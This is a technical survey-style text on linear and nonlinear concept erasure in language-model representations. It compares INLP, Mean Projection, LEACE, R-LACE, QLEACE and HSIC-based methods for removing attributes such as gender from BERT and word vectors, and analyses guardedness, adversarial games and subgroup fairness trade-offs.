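For two of the three labels, INLP lowered accuracy less than the random edit did, so the drop is not evidence that BERT uses those labels. The 779 directions outnumber BERT's 768 dimensions, so they can't all be independent. Mean Projection and LEACE lowered accuracy more than their random controls for every label. These figures come from a single run, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say other runs gave similar results.

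They also gave the edited model the correct labels as extra input. If the edit had removed only label information, this should restore most of the lost accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy rose to about 97% after Mean Projection or LEACE but only to 87% after INLP, which had also removed information that the labels could not replace.

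## Adversarial erasure: the game whose solution the theorem gives

INLP removes the direction of one classifier after another. Adversarial methods instead train the edit and the classifier against each other. Researchers first used these methods while training a whole model, and later to edit the vectors of an already trained one. If the edit is an orthogonal projection and the classifier is linear, the theorem gives the exact solution, so adversarial training is unnecessary.

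### Adversaries that train alongside the model

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on simple tasks, such as predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, while trying to hide the writer's race, gender or age. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector. One smaller network predicted the task label from that vector, and another, the adversary, predicted the protected attribute. Training adjusted the encoder to lower the first network's loss and raise the adversary's.

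They used a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and passes vectors forward unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies gradients by −λ, where λ sets the adversary's influence. The same update that improves the adversary therefore changes the encoder to make the adversary's task harder.

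In one experiment, the task was to predict a tweet's sentiment and the hidden attribute was race, with both labels split 50/50. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same vectors. The new network reached 56.0% accuracy, compared with 64.5% when the encoder had trained without an adversary. For three other combinations of task and attribute, new networks reached 57.3% to 63.1%. Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and groups of up to five adversaries helped in some cases, but none stopped the leakage completely.

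Chance accuracy shows only that the adversary's current weights fail to predict the class. Suppose the representation is a single number, 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the adversary predicts the first class when the number is positive and the second when it is negative. If the encoder swaps the two values, every prediction becomes wrong, but the classes are as easy to separate as before. Guardedness depends on how well the best predictor can do on the finished vectors, so testing it requires training a new predictor on them.

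Some of the leakage may have been specific to the data. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments on gender and age in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. A network trained to predict gender from the adversarially trained vectors was 53.7% accurate on held-out tweets from the same collection, but only 48.3% to 52.6% accurate on five other collections of text. Accuracy on those five was only 50.3% to 51.6% even without an adversary, so the vectors may have held little general information about gender in the first place. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, which Elazar and Goldberg could predict with 59.7% accuracy on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

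The failure was much clearer on the biographies. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict occupation while using gradient reversal to hide gender. The adversary's final accuracy was always below 55%, but new classifiers recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy.

Training-time methods also have conflicting goals, because the encoder must support the main task as well as remove the concept. Kumar and colleagues proved that, when the main-task and concept labels are correlated, an encoder that keeps concept features can score better on the combined objective than a clean encoder. The concept features widen the main classifier's margin, and the adversary is no more accurate than it would be with the clean encoder. In one of their experiments, adversarial training made a classifier rely on a concept that it had not used before.

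### The R-LACE game

Ravfogel and colleagues removed this conflict by keeping the vectors fixed and leaving the main task out of the objective. One player chooses an orthogonal projection P that removes r directions, and the other chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor. For inputs x_n with labels y_n, they write the game as

min_θ max_P Σ_n ℓ(y_n, θᵀPx_n).

One player chooses the predictor to minimize the loss ℓ, and the other chooses the projection to maximize it. The number r is fixed in advance, and the recommended value is the smallest r that makes the loss as high as possible.

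For squared error they found the solution exactly. With X and y as in the discussion of INLP, the best projection removes the single direction Xᵀy:

P = I − Xᵀy yᵀX / (yᵀXXᵀy).

After this edit, PXᵀy = 0, so the least-squares weights are zero. With centred data, the mean squared error equals the variance of the labels. No projection can raise the error above this, because the player who chooses the predictor can always set the weights to zero.

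For logistic regression, they wrote that they were "not able to identify a closed-form solution", so they searched for one numerically. One obstacle is that the set of allowed edits is not convex, because the average of two different projections is not a projection. Their method, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), replaces this set with its convex hull, called the Fantope. In d dimensions, the Fantope consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d − r. An allowed projection has d − r eigenvalues equal to 1 and r equal to 0.

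The paper's formula instead makes the eigenvalues add up to r, which fits the removed part, I − P. The reported result for r = 6 also fits I − P, since six eigenvalues are close to 1 and the rest are close to 0.

The algorithm alternates between the two players:

1. Hold P fixed and take a gradient step on θ that lowers the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and take a gradient step on P that raises the loss.
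3. Make P symmetric and move it to the nearest matrix in the Fantope, by subtracting the same constant from every eigenvalue and clipping the results to between 0 and 1. The constant is the one that gives the required total.
4. After the last round, use the eigenvectors of P to turn it into a true projection.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 50,000 rounds on word vectors. After every 1,000 rounds, they froze P and trained the predictor to convergence. At the end, they kept the P whose trained predictor had the highest loss.

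### The exact solution

If the projection is fixed first, a predictor with an intercept can then be optimized on the projected vectors. This predictor can always output a constant, so no projection can raise its optimal loss above the trivially attainable loss.

Under cross-entropy, the theorem implies that a projection reaches this bound if and only if it makes the class means equal. With two classes, the condition is Pδ = 0. If r = 1 and δ is not zero, the only orthogonal projection that satisfies it is Mean Projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed without deriving it from the game. If r is larger, every optimal projection still removes δ. The other r − 1 directions don't affect the predictor's best loss, so any choice of them is equally good in the game.

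In the earlier two-dimensional example, with normally distributed classes and δ = (1, 0), the lowest expected cross-entropy a linear predictor can reach before any edit is 0.433. This minimum rises to 0.582 if the projection removes (0, 1), to 0.666 if it removes the least-squares direction, (1, −0.8), and to the bound, 0.693, if it removes δ.

With k classes, r = k − 1 is always enough, because the cross-covariance matrix has rank at most k − 1. If r is smaller than the matrix's rank, some difference between the class means always remains, and no projection reaches the bound under cross-entropy.

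Removing δ is optimal for every other convex loss too, but it may not be necessary. In the earlier hinge-loss example, no linear predictor beats the constant guess even before any edit, so every projection is optimal, including those that leave the difference between the means intact.

### The order of play and the missing intercept

Read literally, min_θ max_P means that the predictor's player chooses θ first and the projection's player responds. The projection's player can always remove the direction θ, which gives every input the same score, so the predictor's player can do no better than θ = 0. Every projection gives the same loss when θ = 0, so this order of play doesn't determine which projection to use.

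The two orders of play have the same value when some allowed projection equalises the means. Such a projection and the best constant predictor form an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing only their own choice. But the game singles out δ only if the projection is chosen first. Ravfogel and colleagues follow that order. In their proof for regression, they fix P before finding the best weights, and in their experiments, they evaluate each P by training a predictor on its output.

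Their formula also has no intercept. Zero weights then give every input a score of 0, so the highest possible cross-entropy is 0.693 whatever the class proportions. Setting the gradient at θ = 0 to zero shows that the projection must remove the vector

(2p − 1)m + 2p(1 − p)δ,

where m is the overall mean and p is the share of class 1. This is a multiple of δ if the classes are equally common or the data are centred. Otherwise the overall mean can change the direction a great deal. For a 70/30 label, if m is perpendicular to δ and ten times as long, removing this vector leaves more than 99% of the mean difference.

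Centring the data or adding an intercept solves the problem. The problem probably had little effect on the published gender experiments, because the word labels are evenly split and the biographies went through PCA, which normally centres the data.

### Why gradient training can stop short

In the relaxed game, the scores are linear in P and the loss is convex in the scores, so the loss is convex in P. The player who chooses the projection maximises the loss, so a convex–concave game would require the loss to be concave in P. Ravfogel and colleagues nevertheless describe the game as convex–concave, a type for which algorithms with convergence guarantees exist.

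They also argue that the problem becomes an easy concave one if the predictor always responds optimally, but the two-dimensional example contradicts this. The predictor's best loss is 0.693 after removing (1, 0) and 0.582 after removing (0, 1). The average of these two projections halves every vector, which the predictor can undo by doubling its weights, so its best loss falls back to 0.433. If the best loss were a concave function of the projection, it would be at least 0.637 here, the average of the two losses.

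The relaxation preserves the solution when r = 1. If Pδ = 0, one eigenvalue of P is zero, and the other d − 1 must all equal 1 to reach the required total of d − 1. The only such matrix is Mean Projection. However, alternating gradient steps may not find it. Ravfogel and colleagues saw that the loss did not converge smoothly, and they mention that such training can cycle, with each player reacting to the other's last move, so they tested P at intervals and kept the best version.

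The training signal also weakens near the solution. The gradient for P is proportional to θ, and the best θ shrinks towards zero as the class means approach each other. The amount by which the predictor can improve on a constant guess shrinks faster, with the square of the remaining difference between the means.

In the two-dimensional example, a projection whose direction is one degree away from δ leaves a mean difference of 0.017. The best predictor's loss is then only about 0.00004 lower than that of the constant guess. Its average loss over batches of 128 inputs varies by about 0.0008, roughly 20 times that improvement. A gradient method can therefore get very close to equal means without reaching them, while subtracting one class mean from the other gives δ exactly for the data at hand.

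### Experiments on gender

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested R-LACE on the GloVe vectors of male-associated and female-associated words. Removing one direction lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to almost 50%. INLP did not lower it that far even after removing 20 directions. An older method, which applies PCA to differences between pairs such as "woman" and "man", had little effect when up to ten directions were removed.

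They concluded that a one-dimensional subspace contains all the linear information about gender in these vectors, contrary to the earlier idea that gender needs many directions. The theorem shows that one direction is enough for any two-class label, so this result isn't specific to gender or GloVe.

The next table gives their results for BERT vectors of the biographies. The gender gap is the root mean square of the gaps for the individual occupations. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

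| Model and edit | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no edit | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| Pre-trained, R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| Pre-trained, R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |
| Pre-trained, INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned, no edit | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |
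| Fine-tuned with a linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% | 0.124 |
| Fine-tuned with a nonlinear adversary | 99.6% | 84.9% | 0.128 |

On the pre-trained vectors, R-LACE needed to remove only one direction to hide gender from a linear classifier, while INLP needed to remove about 100. Removing 100 directions with R-LACE lowered occupation accuracy by another 1.6 points and hid gender no better. The gender gap fell far less than gender accuracy did, especially for the fine-tuned model, and Ravfogel and colleagues said the connection between the two was not clear-cut.

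They also applied R-LACE to small greyscale photographs of faces, using the 2,500 pixels as the representation. For each of six attributes, including glasses, smiles and beards, removing one direction brought accuracy to within one percentage point of the majority rate. The theorem makes the edit easy to picture because δ is an image here, the average face with glasses minus the average face without. The edit for glasses gave every face something like sunglasses, so the attribute no longer distinguished the photographs.

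*LEACE* later compared LEACE, R-LACE and INLP on BERT vectors of the biographies. It plotted how well logistic regression recovered gender against the mean squared size of the edit. Only LEACE reached chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster, because it computes its edit from means and covariances instead of learning it by gradient training.

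The comparison left out Mean Projection, the exact solution that R-LACE approximates when it removes one direction. Including it would have shown whether R-LACE's slightly worse result came from imperfect training, the restriction to orthogonal projections, or both. Even a perfectly trained R-LACE would generally change the vectors more than LEACE, which can use an oblique projection.

In the same experiments, LEACE lowered the accuracy of occupation predictions from 79.3% to 77.3% and their gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. Much of the fairness gain therefore depended on keeping the old classifier.

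### Where a numerical search is still useful

If three classes have means that form a triangle, removing only one direction cannot make the means equal. The direction whose removal most hinders a predictor then depends on the loss and on the whole distribution of the vectors, and the theorem does not identify it. An adversarial search can still look for a good direction to remove.

Another case is the kernel predictor, which first turns x into a longer list of features Φ(x), such as products of its coordinates, and then applies a linear predictor to that list. A kernel is a function that computes inner products between such lists without writing them out, so the lists can be infinitely long. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended the R-LACE game to these features, using a 1,024-dimensional approximation to make it practical.

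The theorem also solves this part, because the predictor is linear in the features. For a two-class label, removing the difference between the features' class means is enough, provided those means are finite. Turning the edited features back into an ordinary vector that other models can use is harder, and there may be no exact way to do it.

In the original three-point dataset, the features (x, x²) have class means (0, 0) and (0, 2), so Mean Projection replaces (x, x²) with (x, 0). But only 0 has a square of 0, so the edited features of the points at 2 and −1 do not correspond to any value of x. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to produce vectors whose features were as close as possible to the edited ones.

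They tested this on GloVe vectors. Before the edit, predictors using any of the kernels they tried could recover gender with more than 99% accuracy. After it, a predictor with the same kernel and settings as the edit averaged 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels. The erasure may be incomplete because of errors in the approximate features or in the network that maps them back. The protection was also specific to the kernel and its settings. A polynomial predictor with different settings still reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel they had used for the edit.

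## Accuracy, ranking and nonlinear predictors

Even when the class means are equal, an opponent can recover the concept with a linear classifier chosen for high accuracy rather than low convex loss, or with a nonlinear predictor.

### Accuracy

In the three-point dataset, the rule "class B if x is below −0.5" misclassifies only the inputs at 2, which make up 1/6 of the data. Its accuracy is 5/6, compared with 1/2 for a constant guess, so equal means do not guarantee guardedness under the majority-accuracy definition in *Null It Out*.

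An input counts as one error however far its score lies on the wrong side, so a classifier can be very accurate even when the class means are equal, if the inputs it misclassifies are few and distant. Suppose 99% of class B is at −1 and 1% is at 99, while all of class A is at 0. Both means are 0, and the same rule is 99.5% accurate. Only perfect accuracy is impossible, because it would require different class means.

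In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that a guarantee about cross-entropy does not limit accuracy. Their example is a log-linear model that always gives the correct class a probability slightly above ½, so its accuracy is perfect but its cross-entropy is almost as high as that of a constant guess. The warning is right, but this example can't occur on guarded data. Multiplying the model's weights and intercept by a large constant would push the probability of the correct class towards 1 and the cross-entropy towards zero, which guardedness rules out. The three-point dataset supports the warning without this problem.

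They also proved that defining guardedness by accuracy would limit how differently a linear classifier for another task can treat the two classes. Suppose the classes are equally common and every linear classifier of the concept has accuracy below 50% + ε. Let a linear yes-or-no classifier for some other task accept a share r₁ of one class and r₀ of the other. Guessing the first class when it accepts and the second when it rejects is correct with probability ½ + ½(r₁ − r₀), so the two shares must differ by less than 2ε. Equal means give no such limit, since the rule above accepts two thirds of B and none of A.

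### Ranking and losses that level off

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, called AUC earlier) is the probability that a random input from one class scores higher than a random input from the other. Ties count as half, so a constant score has an AUROC of ½.

In the three-point dataset, the score −x is 0 for all of A, 1 for two thirds of B and −2 for the rest of B. A random input from B scores higher than a random input from A with probability 2/3, so the AUROC is 2/3. As He and colleagues note, a linear score can be informative by this measure even when the class means are equal. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the inputs at 2 to 200 would change the mean of B greatly but leave the AUROC at 2/3.

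Some common training losses also fall outside the theorem, such as squared error after a sigmoid. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns a score s into a probability, and the loss is the squared difference between that probability and the label. For an input in B, with label 1, the loss levels off at 1 as s falls, so it isn't convex in s.

The best constant probability is ½, with an expected loss of ¼. If the score of B is instead c(−x − 0.5), where a larger c makes the sigmoid steeper, the expected loss is 0.261 for c = 1, 0.225 for c = 2 and 0.167 for c = 10. As c grows, the loss approaches 1/6, the error rate of the threshold rule.

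| Measure on the three-point dataset | Best constant guess | Linear predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 at best |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 1 at best |
| Squared error after a sigmoid | 0.25 | about 0.167 |
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| AUROC | 1/2 | 2/3 |

### What ordinary training finds

The usual reply is that standard training does not find these rules. When the class means are equal, an optimally fitted logistic probe makes the same prediction for every input, so its AUROC on its training data is exactly 0.5, as He and colleagues point out. A researcher who tests the three-point dataset with logistic regression would therefore see no sign of the concept.

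The reply also partly applies to squared error after a sigmoid. When the class means are equal, the gradient of any differentiable loss is zero at the best constant guess, even if the loss is not convex. In the three-point dataset, this guess is also a local minimum, because a small weight w raises the expected loss by about w²/16. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights and a zero intercept therefore stays there. If it starts from the score −2x − 1, where the loss is already 0.225, it never reaches the constant guess as long as the steps are small enough.

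The reply needs a strictly convex loss, as hinge loss shows. The same score, −2x − 1, is −1 for A, 1 for the inputs at −1 and −5 for those at 2. Only the inputs at 2, which make up 1/6 of all inputs, have a nonzero loss. Their loss is 6, so the expected hinge loss is 1, the same as for the constant guess. A support vector machine without a penalty on its weights could therefore return a rule that is 5/6 accurate. The usual penalty breaks the tie in favour of zero weights.

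An opponent who wants accuracy can also search directly for the linear rule with the fewest errors. With one coordinate, this only requires trying each possible threshold. In many dimensions, finding the best rule is computationally hard in general, but an opponent may need only a fairly good one.

### Equal means and different spreads

Suppose the representation is a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, with standard deviation 1 in class A and 3 in class B. Both distributions are symmetric about 0, so every linear score has an AUROC of exactly ½. If the classes are equally common, a single threshold that labels every input above 1.57 as B is still 62% accurate. Labelling an input as B whenever its absolute value exceeds 1.57 is 74% accurate, and no classifier does better.

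The second rule uses the distance from zero, |x|, which a small neural network can compute. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, s) for a linear score s, and the sum of max(0, x) and max(0, −x) is |x|. In the three-point dataset, |x| is 0 throughout A and at least 1 throughout B, so two ReLU units followed by a linear layer separate the classes perfectly.

The theorem still explains how the network succeeds. The network's last layer is a linear predictor on the hidden units' outputs, so the theorem's condition of equal class means applies to those outputs. The average outputs of the two units are (0, 0) in A and (2/3, 2/3) in B, although the average of x is 0 in both.

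In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the GloVe vectors of male-associated and female-associated words. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear support vector machine did no better than chance, but a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units predicted the gender association with 85.0% accuracy. They expected this, since INLP is designed only to guard against linear predictors.

### Matching higher moments

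Equalising more averages across the classes is one way to defend against curved predictors. A polynomial predictor of degree N gives each class a score that is a constant plus a weighted sum of products of up to N coordinates. The averages of these products are called moments. Quirke and Belrose proved that if every such moment is the same in all classes, no polynomial predictor of degree N beats the best constant guess under any convex loss. The proof by Jensen's inequality carries over unchanged from the linear case because the scores are linear in the products.

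For N = 2, the condition is that the classes have equal means and equal covariance matrices. For a BERT vector with 768 coordinates, the classes must match on 768 means and 295,296 averages of squares and pairwise products, and degree three adds about 76 million more averages.

Matching the classes' moments up to a given degree protects only against polynomial predictors up to that degree. Suppose half of class A is at −1 and half at 1, while 80% of class B is at −0.5 and 20% at 2. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so if they are equally common, no quadratic predictor gets its expected cross-entropy below 0.693. But the cubic x(x + 0.75)(x − 1.5) is negative at both points of A and positive at both points of B, so multiplying it by a large enough constant brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero.

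### When quadratic erasure backfires

Quirke and Belrose also derived QLEACE, an eraser for the quadratic case. It applies a different affine map to each class, chosen to give all classes the same mean and covariance matrix with the smallest mean squared change. For the two normal distributions above, it doubles every value in A and multiplies every value in B by 2/3, which gives both a standard deviation of 2. The two classes then have identical distributions, so no predictor can distinguish them.

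When data are not normally distributed, as real data are not, an edit that depends on the label can add information about the label. Suppose a pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1 in both classes. If the edit stretches one class to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and shrinks the other to run from 0.1 to 0.9, any value below 0.1 or above 0.9 must come from the first class.

Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers on edited datasets, using the class of the image as the concept to erase. Successful erasure should make learning harder. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which plots cross-entropy on held-out images against the number of training images. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after they normalised every pixel. Lower numbers mean the data were easier to learn.

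| Network | No edit | LEACE | QLEACE | Label-free quadratic | Gradient-based quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 | 10.02 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 | 8.71 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 | 9.29 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 | 5.37 |

QLEACE made learning much harder for the two simpler networks, but it made the data far easier for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Quirke and Belrose call the second effect backfiring. In their main experiments, ConvNeXt and Swin at first learned more slowly from the QLEACE data than from any other version. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply, and it ended below the loss of networks trained on unedited images. QLEACE also backfired on another image dataset, CIFARNet, for all the multilayer perceptrons with two or three layers.

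The label-free version applies LEACE and then removes the directions in which the classes' covariance matrices differ most. Because it treats every image alike, it can't add information about the class, but it leaves some quadratic information in place. In most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone did. The gradient-based version adjusts the images themselves until their class means and covariances nearly match. It did not backfire, but it produces only an edited dataset, with no rule for editing new images.

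Quirke and Belrose advise caution with quadratic erasure, citing backfiring "in all of our quadratic concept erasure methods", but they report it only for QLEACE in their results. The advice is still reasonable, since none of the three methods combined full quadratic erasure, protection against backfiring and a rule for new data.

### Classifiers that use guarded vectors

An ordinary classifier for another task can also introduce a nonlinear step. *Null It Out* argued that if gender is linearly guarded in the input to a network's last layer, that layer "will have no knowledge" of gender when it predicts an occupation. This holds for the layer's scores, because any linear predictor of gender from the scores is also a linear predictor of gender from the layer's input. But the classifier then picks the label with the highest score, which is a nonlinear operation.

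In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues asked how much a downstream classifier's predicted labels reveal about the erased concept. Their positive result covers classifiers with two labels and assumes that the vectors are guarded against thresholded log-linear models, which output only two fixed probabilities, such as 0.9 on one side of a boundary and 0.1 on the other. An opponent who sees only the classifier's label can assign one probability to each label. The classifier and the opponent together therefore form another thresholded model of the original vector, and the assumption rules out success by any such model.

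This assumption is stronger than equal means. In the three-point dataset, suppose the downstream classifier outputs "yes" when x is below −0.5 and "no" otherwise. Every "yes" input belongs to B, as do a quarter of the "no" inputs. An opponent who sees only these outputs can get an expected cross-entropy arbitrarily close to 0.375, compared with 0.693 for a constant guess. Even a binary classifier's decisions can therefore reveal information about the class despite linear guardedness.

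Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE, which guards against ordinary log-linear models, to the BERT vectors of the biographies and trained binary classifiers to distinguish 15 random pairs of occupations. The predicted occupations revealed much less about gender than the unedited vectors did. When they instead trained the binary classifier to reveal gender, it revealed more, though still less than the unedited vectors. They attributed the leak to R-LACE generalising imperfectly to new data. The gap between ordinary and thresholded guardedness could be another cause.

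With more labels, the leak can be complete. Their construction uses four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane. In one example, the clusters are equally common and lie at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The first and third belong to one class of the concept, and the second and fourth to the other. Both class means are (0, 0), so the data are linearly guarded.

A classifier with four labels can give each label a weight vector that points towards its own cluster: α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), with α > 0. At the point (1, 1), the four scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities, gives the first label 99.5%. The classifier therefore identifies the quadrant, which determines the concept.

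A linear predictor is enough for the last step. When the predicted label is written as four indicators, its class means are (½, 0, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 0, ½), which differ even though the class means of the original vectors are equal. Ravfogel and colleagues extended the construction to any data that a set of hyperplanes divides into regions that each contain a single value of the concept. If each region has its own label, the predicted labels can reveal a binary concept completely.

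They then looked for such classifiers on the biographies after R-LACE, with between 2 and 64 labels. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. These labels came from classifiers trained to reveal gender, so the result establishes how much a downstream classifier could leak, but not how much a typical occupation classifier does.

### Erasers that aim for independence

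Only statistical independence ensures that no predictor beats the constant guess. If some region of the space contains a larger share of one class than of another, an indicator for that region has unequal class means, so a linear function of the indicator beats the constant guess. Two methods from 2026 target independence directly, and both measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

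HSIC extends the zero-covariance condition to kernel features. It is the sum of the squared singular values of the covariance between kernel features of the vector and kernel features of the label. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the label are independent.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain why applying a linear eraser to kernel features falls short of this. It guards only against predictors that are linear in those features, and an opponent can apply a further nonlinear function to them. Their method, Obliviator, measures dependence after the edit instead. It alternates between two steps:

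1. Train a neural network to produce new vectors with a low HSIC with the unwanted attribute. The training also rewards a high HSIC with the original vectors and, if they are available, with the labels of the main task.
2. Choose functions of the new vectors that carry as much of the useful information as possible and have zero covariance with kernel features of the attribute. Their outputs become the input to the next round.

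Akbari and colleagues measured leakage by the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes. On vectors from a fine-tuned BERT model, Obliviator reduced this accuracy to about the majority rate for gender in the biographies and for race, as inferred from dialect, in two sets of tweets. The best earlier method left it 12 to 14 percentage points above the majority rate.

Erasure lowers accuracy on the main task by an amount that depends on the data. In one test, they selected tweets so that 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. Stronger skews of this kind made erasure lower accuracy more, which they attribute to a biased estimate of HSIC. Independence can itself reduce accuracy. If the data has equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and the same 80/20 skew, a classifier that uses only vectors independent of dialect must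 label the same share of tweets as happy in both dialects. The true shares are 80% and 20%, so it must be wrong at least 30% of the time.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses a simpler design. An encoder turns the original vector into an erased one, and a decoder estimates the original from the erased vector and the concept label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the erased vector doesn't need to contain the concept. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between the erased vector and the concept.

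The table compares the two methods on the biographies, using vectors from four language models. Obliviator's figures cover versions trained with and without occupation labels, which the autoencoder does not use.

| Vectors from | Approximate gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
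| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

The autoencoder preserved more occupation accuracy in every case, although 63% gender accuracy on the Llama vectors is still well above the majority rate.

Its formal guarantee holds when the decoder reconstructs every vector perfectly and the erased vector is independent of the concept. No predictor can then recover the concept from the erased vector, and no other encoding that is independent of the concept retains more information about the original vector. Training uses a finite sample and a non-convex objective, so it may not meet these conditions.

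The guarantee also assumes that the concept and a remainder independent of it together determine each vector. The biographies violate this assumption, because occupation is part of the remainder and is correlated with gender. The same paper simulated such violations by making one of three hidden coordinates increasingly dependent on a four-class concept. A nonlinear probe's accuracy stayed at the chance rate of 25% throughout. As the dependence grew, the erased vectors lost information about that coordinate but retained almost all the information about the other two.

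## Subgroups, new data and means that are only nearly equal

The theorem applies to one distribution at a time. An edit that equalises the class means over a whole dataset of biographies can leave them different within a subgroup, such as nurses, or in new data, such as next year's biographies.

### Guarded as a whole but not in its parts

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of female nurses, male nurses, female surgeons and male surgeons. One coordinate is 1 for every female nurse and every male surgeon, and −1 for everyone else. It averages 0 among women and 0 among men, so it linearly guards gender over the whole dataset. But among the nurses alone, it is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so it predicts gender perfectly.

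Ravfogel and colleagues warned in *Null It Out* (2020) that this could happen, also using nurses as their example. They changed INLP to train each round's gender classifier on one randomly chosen occupation, because fairness measures often compare women and men within an occupation. They then retrained the occupation classifier on the edited vectors.

On BERT vectors, the gender gap in true positive rate (the share of an occupation's members whom the classifier labels correctly) fell from 0.184 to 0.095. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its proportion of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470. Accuracy at predicting occupation also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

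The biography experiment in *LEACE* instead equalised the means over all biographies. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and its correlation with the proportion of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the occupation classifier then raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about 65% of the reduction.

The theorem is compatible with both the fall and the rise, because true positive rates compare female nurses with male nurses, and LEACE did not equalise the means of those two groups. A refitted classifier can use the remaining differences if they help it predict occupations.

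INLP kept the gap low even after retraining, which suggests that erasing gender within occupations helps. But it also used 300 classifiers and reduced accuracy more, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of working within occupations.

### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

He et al. proved that it is impossible to guard gender both overall and within each occupation if occupation is associated with gender and the vectors still carry a linear signal about occupation.

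Let Y be a task label and Z a sensitive label, each 0 or 1. Let q be the share of inputs with Y = 1, and let r₁ and r₀ be the shares with Z = 1 in the task classes Y = 1 and Y = 0. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean vectors of X in these classes, and let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances between X and Z within each class.

By the law of total covariance, the overall covariance is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance between the groups' averages. In task class y, the averages of X and Z are μ_y and r_y. Since Y has only two values, the covariance between these averages is q(1 − q) times the product of their differences. Therefore

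Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Overall guardedness makes the left side zero, and guardedness within each task class makes c₀ and c₁ zero. If both hold, the last term must also be zero. But q(1 − q) is not zero because both task classes occur, and r₁ differs from r₀ because the labels are associated. So μ₁ = μ₀, and by the theorem no linear predictor of the task can beat a constant guess.

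For example, suppose a dataset is half nurses and half surgeons, and 80% of the nurses but 20% of the surgeons are women. A score of 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons averages 0.8 among women and 0.2 among men. An edit that equalises these averages while keeping nurses 1 point above surgeons within each gender has to lower the women's scores by 0.6 relative to the men's.

| | Score for women | Score for men |
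|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1 |
| Surgeons | −0.6 | 0 |

Both genders now average 0.2, but within each occupation women score 0.6 lower than men. The edit has also narrowed the gap between female nurses and male surgeons, who together make up 80% of the data, from 1 point to 0.4. If the scores are noisy, a classifier will confuse these two groups more often.

Using a different eraser doesn't avoid this. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the task, so it must leave some covariance with the sensitive label Z inside a task class. He and colleagues also proved a nonlinear version: if the edited vector is fully independent of Z, any score that carries information about an associated task must depend on Z within at least one task class.

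When the two labels are independent, the conflict disappears, but overall erasure still doesn't ensure guardedness within the task classes. LEACE removes only the direction of Cov(X, Z), so it removes c₀ and c₁ only if both are multiples of that direction. In the example with four equally common groups, Cov(X, Z) is zero, so LEACE would change nothing.

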